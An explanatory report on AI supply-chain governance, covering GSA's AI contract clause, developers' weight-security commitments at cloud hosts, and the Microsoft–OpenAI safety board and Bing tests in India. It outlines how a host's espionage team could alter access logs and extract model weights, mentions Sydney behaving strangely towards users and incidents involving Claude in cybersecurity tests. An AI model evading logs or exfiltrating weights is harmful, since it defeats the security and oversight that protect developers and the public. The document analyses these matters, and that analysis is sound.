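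The European Commission must publish guidance on voluntary model clauses by 26 July 2027. It consulted on its guidelines in summer 2026 and plans to adopt a set in early 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). In *European Commission Opens Consultation on CS3D Implementation Guidelines* (2026), K&L Gates expects the model clauses to help companies obtain assurances without inappropriately transferring their own legal duties to suppliers. Because the clauses will be voluntary, a brand can still draft its own, within the limits on unfair terms for smaller firms.

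## What would the US government's proposed clause for language models pass down?

The clause passes down duties to protect the government's data, limit foreign control over the models the government uses, and keep those models' answers accurate. It includes no duty to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon. Even so, it is the fullest attempt so far to write a flow-down clause for an AI supply chain.

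The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, drafted clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation (the GSAR) in March 2026 and rewrote it in June. The clause is no longer just a proposal. GSA issued a final version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October, although GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking. In each version, GSA changed which of the firms behind an AI product would have to accept the clause.

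### One category, then four roles

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used a single category, "service provider", for any entity that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system without being a party to the contract, whether or not it was a subcontractor. The draft made the contractor responsible for every service provider's adherence to the clause.

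Suppose an agency orders a chatbot to answer its employees' questions about their benefits. A small reseller configured and sells the chatbot, a large developer trained the underlying model, and a cloud company runs the model in its data centres.

Only the reseller would have signed the March clause. Many of its paragraphs set out what "the Contractor and Service Provider must" do, and the developer and the cloud company were both service providers, but a contract doesn't bind a firm just by mentioning it. The draft didn't tell the reseller to put the clause into its own contracts, but it made the reseller responsible for the other two firms, much as the defence cybersecurity clause makes a contractor responsible for its cloud provider. The reseller would have carried the whole risk unless it got matching promises from both firms.

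In June GSA replaced the single category with four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes.

- The LLM developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- The LLM system operator hosts the model and runs it on cloud infrastructure.
- The LLM system integrator chooses the model and adapts it to a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions or connecting it to a set of documents.
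- The LLM service provider delivers the finished product to government users.

Each role had its own companion clause, and the prime contractor had to pass the right one to each firm. In the example, the reseller is the prime contractor, so it signs the main clause. It must then get the developer to sign the developer's companion clause and the cloud company to sign the system operator's. The reseller does the integrator's and service provider's work itself. If it had bought the finished chatbot from a software company instead, that company would have signed the companion clauses for both roles, because a firm with several roles signs several companion clauses, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026).

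The developer's signature is the hardest to get. If the reseller buys access to the model through the cloud company, it has no contract with the developer that could include the clause.

### What the firms would have owed

The June draft's main duties appear below, with the firms that would have had to do most of the work in the example. Those firms are often not the one that signed the main clause.

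| Subject | Main duty in the June draft | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Encrypt government data, limit human access, keep the data in approved places and delete them at the end | Cloud company |
| Training | Don't use government data to train or fine-tune models | Developer and reseller |
| Incidents | Notify the contracting officer within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep logs for 90 days | Reseller, relying on the cloud company |
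| Foreign control | Favour models that US-incorporated firms develop, manage and operate, and avoid components under an adversary government's control | Developer and cloud company |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Make sure the model answers truthfully and doesn't slant its answers towards an ideology | Developer, and reseller when configuring |

Government data include both the questions employees type and the answers they receive, so the ban on training stops a developer from using either to improve its next model. The March draft also required "eyes off" handling, which let staff look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. It required the firms to log and justify each look, and it let the government see the log.

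Incident reporting depends on the firms telling each other what has happened. Under the March draft, the 72-hour reporting period ran from the discovery of a confirmed or suspected incident, and either the contractor or the service provider could report it. The June draft put the duty on the contractor, even for incidents at other firms. If hackers broke into the cloud company's servers, the reseller, as the contractor, could report only what the cloud company had told it, so it would need a contract requiring the cloud company to notify it promptly.

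GSA changed the foreign-control terms more. The March draft allowed only "American AI Systems" and banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. In the June draft, GSA asked contractors to "maximize" their use of American models and allowed incidental foreign components that created no security or control risk. Software companies still objected that they often couldn't trace a model's origins. Developers commonly fine-tune an existing model or train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the new model's documentation may not mention the original.

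The "unbiased AI principles" come from a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The June draft removed the example but kept the principles. A contractor that broke them could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. In June GSA added written notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

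Both drafts also required the contractor to tell the government which firms were in the chain. Under the June draft, the contractor had to disclose every LLM and every firm in one of the four roles within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date. The March draft required the contractor to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider, much like the notice that data-protection law requires for new sub-processors. These disclosures would help the agency find the right firm after a breach, even if that firm had not signed anything.

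### Can terms flow up?

Flow-down clauses work best when the firm passing them down is an important customer. The manufacturer in the vehicle example can refuse to buy from a machine shop that won't sign, but a small reseller has no such power over a large AI developer. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade association, called the result "flow ups" in its comments on the June draft.

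The Alliance argued that contractors generally can't make developers accept any terms, and that the same problem can arise with hosts and integrators. It also pointed out that a machine shop hired for a particular government contract, as in ordinary subcontracting, understands that it must accept the government's terms. A reseller's agreement with a developer usually isn't tied to any one contract, so the developer may never have considered government terms.

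The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) added that resellers lack technical access as well as bargaining power. They can't guarantee that someone else's model is neutral or stop its developer's staff from reading conversations. The proposed clause would also require them to state, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign law. The Coalition said developers don't usually tell their customers this.

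The June draft took precedence over the contractor's commercial agreements, but only between the government and the reseller. The developer's terms would still govern its dealings with the reseller. The Coalition therefore asked for a safe harbour to protect a contractor when a developer refused to cooperate. ACT (2026), which represents app makers and other small technology firms, asked GSA to limit flow-down to "reasonable and practicable steps".

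Three senators had made a similar complaint on 11 June, six days before GSA published the second draft. They wrote that the clause exposed prime contractors to liability for AI subcontractors, including those with no direct contract with a federal agency.

The objection is hardest to answer for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The publisher receives no money from the reseller, has no reason to sign a government clause and may not know that the reseller exists. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for these developers. ACT wanted GSA to exempt open-weight developers that don't host services.

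The objection is weaker for a developer that wants federal business, because it could publish one set of government terms for all its resellers, as large cloud providers do with their data-processing agreements. Some of the companies that the Alliance says resellers can't reach are also its members, which include OpenAI and Microsoft. But the June draft gave resellers no way to make a developer publish such terms.

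The June draft answered part of the objection. A reseller would have had to ask the developer only for promises about the developer's own role, which the Alliance called a meaningful improvement. The reseller would also have owed "due diligence" over the other firms, a lighter duty than the outright responsibility in the March draft. But it would still have needed a signature from a company that might not respond. GSA seemed unsure that the arrangement would work, since it asked in its request for public comment whether contractors understood how to implement the flow-down clauses.

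The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, but the separate paragraph on flow-down didn't repeat the exemption. The Alliance warned that the clause could therefore bind suppliers GSA had meant to exempt.

### The final version follows the data

GSA's final version drops the four role definitions. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that contractors must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. A firm counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that Nvidia had asked for this over the summer, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

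The three versions treat the firms in the chatbot example differently:

| Firm | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Signs the clause and answers for the others | Signs the main clause | Signs the clause |
| Cloud company | Signs nothing under the clause | Signs the system operator's companion clause | Must accept the clause, because it handles the agency's data |
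| Developer | Signs nothing under the clause | Signs the developer's companion clause | Must accept the clause only if it handles the agency's data |

The reseller must pass the clause to a developer that runs the model itself, because that developer receives the employees' questions. If the developer only licenses the model to the cloud company and never sees the questions, the reseller needs nothing from it.

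This removes the flow-up problem in many cases, but it can leave a duty with a firm that cannot fully carry it out. The final clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A reseller can configure the model, but only the developer can train it. If the developer never handles government data, the clause does not cover it, even though it is best able to do the work, and the reseller can do little except choose another model.

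The contractor also remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. It can use flow-down clauses, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks as evidence of compliance. The signed statements have the same weakness as the defence suppliers' self-assessments.

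Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down for a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data. A model whose developer publishes only the weights doesn't qualify, so the exemption doesn't help a reseller that has built its product on one. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can examine a fully open model's origins much more easily.

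Most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" has gone. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, to the removal. But contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that nobody can be sure what that phrase means.

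Because GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, officials could use it at once, and they can add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA also planned to include it in a November update of its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as yet to come. The clause has been in effect for less than two months, too short a time to show whether large developers will accept it from small resellers.

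### Use rights, weights and safety

The March draft could have overridden some of a developer's own safety rules. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released the draft soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a similar demand.

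Suppose the developer's policy forbids using its model for mass surveillance, and an agency wants to use the chatbot for mass surveillance that is legal. Under the March draft, the reseller would have promised the agency a use that the developer had never allowed the reseller to sell. The draft stated that nobody had to retrain the model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model might have survived. A separate filter blocking the same requests would have been harder to defend.

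GSA withdrew the broad licence in June. The replacement covered only the purposes and work defined in the contract, and only the features that the contractor sold commercially. But the licence was still "irrevocable" for the duration of the work, and the Business Software Alliance worried that this might prevent a contractor from cutting off a customer that misused the model. A safety clause would need to specify whether the contractor can do so, because suspending access is one of a developer's main ways to respond to misuse.

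Under the June draft, contractors also didn't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets when the government requested documents. This provision didn't require anyone to protect the weights from theft. The cloud company's duties covered government data, which doesn't include a commercial model's weights. Good security for the agency's questions might also protect weights on the same servers, but those duties wouldn't make the cloud company treat the weights as the more valuable target.

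The closest thing to a safety term in the final clause is the contractor's duty to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The government can also run its own safety tests and suspend its use of the model at any time. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the combination of notice, access to the replacement model and buyer-run tests, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

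These terms would help an agency notice that its chatbot had become less safe. But they set no level of dangerous ability at which a developer must stop or add protections, and they don't require tests for biological or cyber weapons before release. The agency could suspend only its own use of the model. A private customer could use the same model to plan a biological attack without any firm in the chain breaching the clause.

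## Do AI developers' security commitments cover the companies that train and host their models?

AI developers' security commitments only partly cover the companies that train and host their models. A promise to protect model weights should hold wherever the weights are, including in a host's data centre. But the published frameworks mostly describe the developer's own precautions and contain little about what a host or a training contractor must do. The contracts that would bind those companies are not public.

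Suppose a developer rents machines in a cloud company's data centre and copies the weights of its newest model onto them. The developer has promised the public that the weights won't be stolen. But the cloud company's technician, who replaces failed parts in those machines, has made no promises to the developer and may not know whose model the machines are running.

### The sentence Anthropic removed

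Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into levels, and Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was meant to stop users from getting serious help with weapons, and it also required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing model weights.

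Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This duty fell on Anthropic alone and called for a written explanation, not a contract. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) went further, stating that outside partners "must implement equivalent security controls". It gave nine examples, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insider threats.

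Two of Anthropic's controls show why equivalent security is hard to achieve on another company's premises. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are so large that its security team should have time to notice a theft. But a technician in the host's data centre can open a machine without Anthropic's permission, and a limit on network traffic doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a drive. The host would need its own rules for opening machines and removing drives.

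If Anthropic wrote the nine controls into its hosting contracts, the result would resemble the defence cybersecurity clause's rule for cloud providers. Under that rule, an accredited outside assessor judges whether a provider's security is equivalent. Anthropic's report names no one to make that judgment, and its list of controls doesn't require the host to impose them on its own contractors. The controls might therefore not cover the technician if he or she worked for a maintenance firm.

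Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version now in force, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and no longer includes the sentence about partners' environments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a general reason for dropping detailed standards for future models, but none specific to hosts. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and preferred to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

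Part of the old promise remains. Anthropic still plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and the requirement for partners was part of how it met ASL-3 in 2025. However, it may change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust, and it publishes updates in its Risk Reports, issued every three to six months. Anthropic must keep to any safeguard described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy departures. A Risk Report that described the controls at each host would therefore restore much of what the deleted sentence required. An Anthropic officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

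Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In its summary of the compliance framework, Anthropic says the document covers, among other things, how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, but doesn't mention the companies that store the weights.

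### A vendor code that does flow down

Anthropic uses a flow-down clause, but mainly for subjects other than security. Its suppliers must follow a Vendor Code of Conduct and apply equivalent standards across their own supply chains, according to the July 2026 update of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its voluntary commitments. The code covers legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection and privacy. It works in the same way as the clothing brands' codes and probably has the same weakness.

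Vendors that store, process or host Anthropic's data or infrastructure must accept extra security terms in their contracts. They must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These terms could apply to a cloud host or to a company that prepares training data. All three requirements are ordinary good practice, and a vendor could meet them without any measure designed to protect model weights.

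Anthropic mentions passing standards further down the supply chain only in connection with the code. Its security terms may stop at the first tier of suppliers unless the contracts require more. A firm three steps away from Anthropic may therefore have to meet its standards on forced labour but not on security, although a stolen copy of the weights would do the same harm whichever firm lost it.

### What the other developers promise

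OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The version published in April 2025 required safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reached the framework's highest capability threshold. This matters for hosts because the weights of a model in training may be on rented machines. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the new laws.

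OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme that protects weights, training data and customer data. OpenAI aligns the programme with several international standards, including ISO 27017, which helps cloud customers and providers divide responsibilities between them. The reference to this standard is the closest the programme's description comes to addressing hosts. A customer following the standard should have agreed with its host which of them vets technicians, but the framework doesn't report what OpenAI and its hosts have agreed.

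OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and as they move between machines, requires more than one person's approval for access, and keeps detailed logs. The encryption protects the weights if a drive is stolen. But a chip ordinarily needs the weights in readable form to run the model, so they are exposed in the machine's memory while it runs, unless the hardware has special protection. The hosting company's staff are among the few people who can physically reach that memory.

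The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories a further reason to address their hosts' security. OpenAI presents its governance framework as its public summary under this code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison of companies' frameworks, quotes the code's commitment that signatories will provide adequate cybersecurity for their models "and physical infrastructure along the entire lifecycle". A developer that rents its data centres can protect the physical infrastructure only by getting the owner to do it, so the commitment practically requires a security term in the lease.

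Google is in a different position because it runs its own data centres. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to penetration tests of "security infrastructure at Google". When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's machines, the developer and the host belong to the same group, so the developer doesn't need a contract to hold the data-centre technicians' employer to its security commitments. Outside contractors could still work in the building.

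The April 2026 version also raised the recommended security level for models that could be badly misused. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the new level starts from the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer did this, one developer's use of a poorly secured host could lower the standard for all of them.

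Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also have frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes all three among the twelve it analyses. METR treats the security of model weights as a common component and defines it as measures to prevent access by "unauthorized actors". That definition clearly covers a burglar, but it's unclear whether it covers a technician at the host, because the developer has authorised the host to run the model and hasn't necessarily authorised anyone there to look at the weights.

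Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models, but METR lists them as developers. A company's policy on the dangers of its own models doesn't commit it to protecting the weights it stores for a customer. For that, Anthropic would have to rely on its hosting contract or the host's general security standards. State law doesn't fill the gap either, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

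### The dispute over Claude's weights

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, publicly argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He had sent the company a similar report a month or two earlier. His argument has four steps.

1. Version 2.2 listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic had to protect its weights against.
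2. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many parts of the world, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled.
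4. A competent team with that kind of access could get the weights out of a working machine without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred the second step from the regions where customers can use Claude. He based the fourth partly on an Anthropic paper about running models on hardware that hides them from its operator. Most of the measures in the paper were not standard in data centres, so he inferred that Anthropic's hosts hadn't fully adopted them.

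He did not think such a theft was likely. He gave about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. His complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific promise and should keep it; he did not call its choice of hosts reckless. In a postscript, he suggested with much less certainty that the newly announced arrangement with Microsoft might let in a wider range of thieves, because he believed Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies'.

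Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections, without exception, to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka answered that Anthropic was keeping its promise if this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton then pointed to the May 2025 policy change, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. A second Anthropic employee also said that this exclusion put Habryka's scenario out of scope.

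Anthropic has two separate defences. The first is that the security measures work everywhere. The second is that the policy never promised to stop this particular attacker, in which case it doesn't matter whether the measures would. Anthropic might be right on both, but outsiders can check only the second, by reading the policy.

The participants also disagreed about the technical protections on customers' data. One pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that people who can take hardware apart have a long record of defeating such protections. NCC Group's finding is good evidence that the system protects against an administrator who tries to log in, but weaker evidence that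 it protects against a team with an executive's permission to open the machine. The finding also covers only Amazon, one of the three hosts.

### Is a host's employee an "insider"?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy distinguished two kinds of insider by their access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders, who have no such access. The promise did not cover sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access or can request temporary access. The policy did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic, and the argument over this produced three possible readings.

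| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Where that leaves the host's people | Was Anthropic keeping its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic employee with access to the systems | They are outsiders, and an espionage team among them is in scope | Only if the technical protections would probably stop them |
| Anyone with access to the systems, whoever employs them | Data-centre staff, and probably the executives above them, are out of scope | Yes, as far as this threat goes |
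| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | A few are out of scope, and the rest are in scope | For most of them, only if the technical protections would probably stop them |

Habryka held the first reading. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the second reading would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Many of those people would work for companies that compete with Anthropic in developing models.

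The second employee defended a broad meaning of "insider", citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition depends on authorised access rather than employer. This is reasonable, because someone with a building pass is hard to stop whether they work for Anthropic or Amazon. But he then said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, which is the third reading, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had that authorisation. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead of weights.

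That answer made the exclusion narrower and more reasonable, but it also brought most of the host's staff back into scope. Habryka pointed out that the technician has access to the machine but no authority to touch the weights, so under the third reading Anthropic had promised protection against him. The employee thought it would be quite difficult for such people to get the weights out, though he wasn't personally confident of it, and the discussion returned to how well the weights were secured.

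The wording supports Habryka. The footnote that defines the two kinds of insider is attached to the phrase "internal employees". In the policy's changelog, which is still published, Anthropic justifies the exclusion on the ground that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. That would be a strange way to describe the staff of three of the world's largest companies, but it fits Anthropic's own engineers. The best evidence against Habryka is that the list of controls for partners includes protection against insider threats. Anthropic evidently recognised that partners have insiders too, though the list doesn't settle whether they counted as insiders for the exclusion.

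Even if that reading of the word is correct, it doesn't prove a breach. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against "most" attackers' attempts, which doesn't guarantee protection against every espionage team, and a host's own team would be among the best placed. Nobody outside the companies knows what attacks the hosts' machines would withstand. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft might show which employees may approach the machines, who keeps the logs and whether Anthropic can inspect them, but none of those contracts is public.

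Under the first reading, Anthropic must guard against theft by the companies that host its models, which is expensive and may not be possible with current hardware. Under the second, the promise leaves out the people with the easiest access to the weights. The employee's substantive defence was that this was acceptable for the models of the time, because he worried mainly about individuals or small groups of terrorists and did not think theft by a rival company would add much to that danger. This view of the risk is reasonable, but it would have been much easier to accept if the policy had stated that Anthropic was not promising to keep its weights safe from its hosts.

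The employee said he would press for the next version to clarify the point, but the rewrite removed the detailed standard that contained it. Anthropic now addresses the threat from other companies more directly, in recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to following alone. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers secure their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined, a developer could follow the recommendation without defending against its hosts, so much would depend on how well the regime policed them.

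The same recommendations include limits on what "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive, can do with the most capable models. Such limits would be useful for the firms that help train models. A contractor who writes example answers may never see the weights but could add harmful examples to the training data, and encrypting the weights would not prevent this. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for training data that doesn't fit its published principles. This search might catch a contractor's harmful examples after they arrive, regardless of what the contract required.

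### Leaks through vendors

Two incidents in 2025 show how outsiders can reach a developer's information through a vendor, though neither involved model weights. In one, which OpenAI disclosed in November, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used, and copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who build products on OpenAI's models. The attacker did not get their conversations or passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for vendors.

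The other incident involved Scale AI, a contractor that hires people to prepare and check training data. In June, Business Insider reported that the company had left documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI online, where anyone with the link could open them. Scale AI then turned off public sharing. A term requiring each vendor to restrict access to project documents would have covered this lapse, but might not have prevented it, since Scale AI presumably already owed its customers confidentiality.

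These cases are weak evidence about how safe model weights are with a host, because a host has far better security than a typical vendor and far more to lose. But the cases do suggest that a framework focused mainly on weights will leave out much of what vendors hold.

Developers have been more demanding with the outside organisations that test their models. In 2026, after incidents involving Claude during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It has since resumed them with new requirements for organisations that do high-risk testing, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a post by the privacy-software company Captain Compliance. For its Astra model, OpenAI promised to give outside testers "recommended security controls" for riskier work. These recommendations are weaker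 than requirements, but either company can refuse access to testers that ignore its security terms.

A developer has less power over a host. It can't easily withhold its model from the company whose chips run it, and moving to another host may take months, if another has the capacity. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* suggested a way around this. Governments could require two security practices in their contracts with both AI companies and cloud providers, including a rule that two people must approve sensitive access. Because a few cloud providers supply so many developers, Anthropic expected this to work much like regulating the whole market. The General Services Administration's clause can now bind those providers, but it doesn't require them to protect a developer's weights.

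## What binds a partner or joint venture that deploys a developer's models?

A company that deploys a developer's models has to follow the developer's safety rules only if it has agreed to them or a law imposes them. Most of these agreements are private, and usually only the developer can enforce them. A joint venture is a separate company, so its owners' promises don't automatically bind it.

### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

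The best-documented attempt to hold a partner to a safety commitment is the Deployment Safety Board, through which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reviewed new models. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a policy update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021 and together defined capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include adding it to a partner's search engine.

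Staff prepared detailed files for the board on how they had tested the model and reduced its risks. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, because a product can have protections that the bare model lacks, such as filters on its answers.

A shared board has an advantage over a flow-down clause. Microsoft helped set the thresholds and could see the evidence, whereas the machine shop in the defence example receives terms that other people wrote. But Microsoft doesn't explain in its description what would happen if one company skipped the review, or whether a small trial with real users counted as a release.

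### What happened in India

Microsoft tested a chat feature for its Bing search engine in India for years before launching it more widely. A user there complained about the chatbot, known as Sydney, on 23 November 2022, according to Fortune (2023). When Sydney's strange behaviour became news the following February, a Microsoft spokesperson said the Indian tests had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models", but didn't identify them in the statement published in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*.

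In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave the New York Times a different account, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

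Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

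Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). If these reports are right, Microsoft went ahead despite the developer's warnings.

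### Who found out, and what followed

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, reported that an employee stopped director Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, including a remark by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

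The investigation mainly added names and a witness willing to be quoted. An earlier book extract by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had already described Altman's failure to tell the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that extract, also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

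None of these accounts describes any penalty for Microsoft, which launched the new Bing in February 2023. The episode contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman. They dismissed him that November, but he returned within days.

Testimony in 2026 suggested that people inside OpenAI could bypass the safety review too. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable mission. In a deposition, Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, according to the Piedmont Exedra. No court ruled on either allegation, because the judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late (PBS, *Jury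 throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Much of this evidence is second-hand, and neither company has published the board's records. But Microsoft has confirmed that the Indian tests used GPT-4, which was the most important point in dispute. It is less certain that the tests lacked approval, though Kokotajlo, Hagey and the New Yorker all report that they did. Despite this uncertainty, the arrangement was clearly weak, because OpenAI was the only outside party in a position to object and it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

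Public summaries of the later agreements don't show whether the board still has a role. When the companies restructured their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and cover even models that reach artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails". They didn't define the guardrails or mention the board. In April 2026 they revised the deal to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and again didn't mention the board in their public summary. A board with only two member companies wouldn't cover those other providers.

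### How usage policies reach a platform's customers

Developers also publish usage policies, which forbid customers to use a model to do things such as build weapons or break into computers. Suppose a developer offers its model through a cloud platform. A software company builds a customer-service tool on the platform and sells it to a shop. An employee of the shop then uses the tool to write fraudulent emails. The developer's policy forbids this, but the developer has no direct contract with the shop or its employee.

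Platforms handle the first step in different ways. To use Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, customers must accept Anthropic's terms, which include its usage policy. Microsoft instead applies its own code of conduct to customers who use OpenAI's models on its Azure platform. Either way, the software company is responsible for what happens under its account, so it has good reason to put the same restrictions in its contract with the shop. A platform or developer can also require it to do so.

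Some model licences contain explicit flow-down clauses, much like those in defence contracts. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, used for the 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, lists forbidden uses, such as exploiting children or giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include those restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the recipient. But since anyone could download the model's weights, the licensor has no list of the people who hold them and can't switch off their copies.

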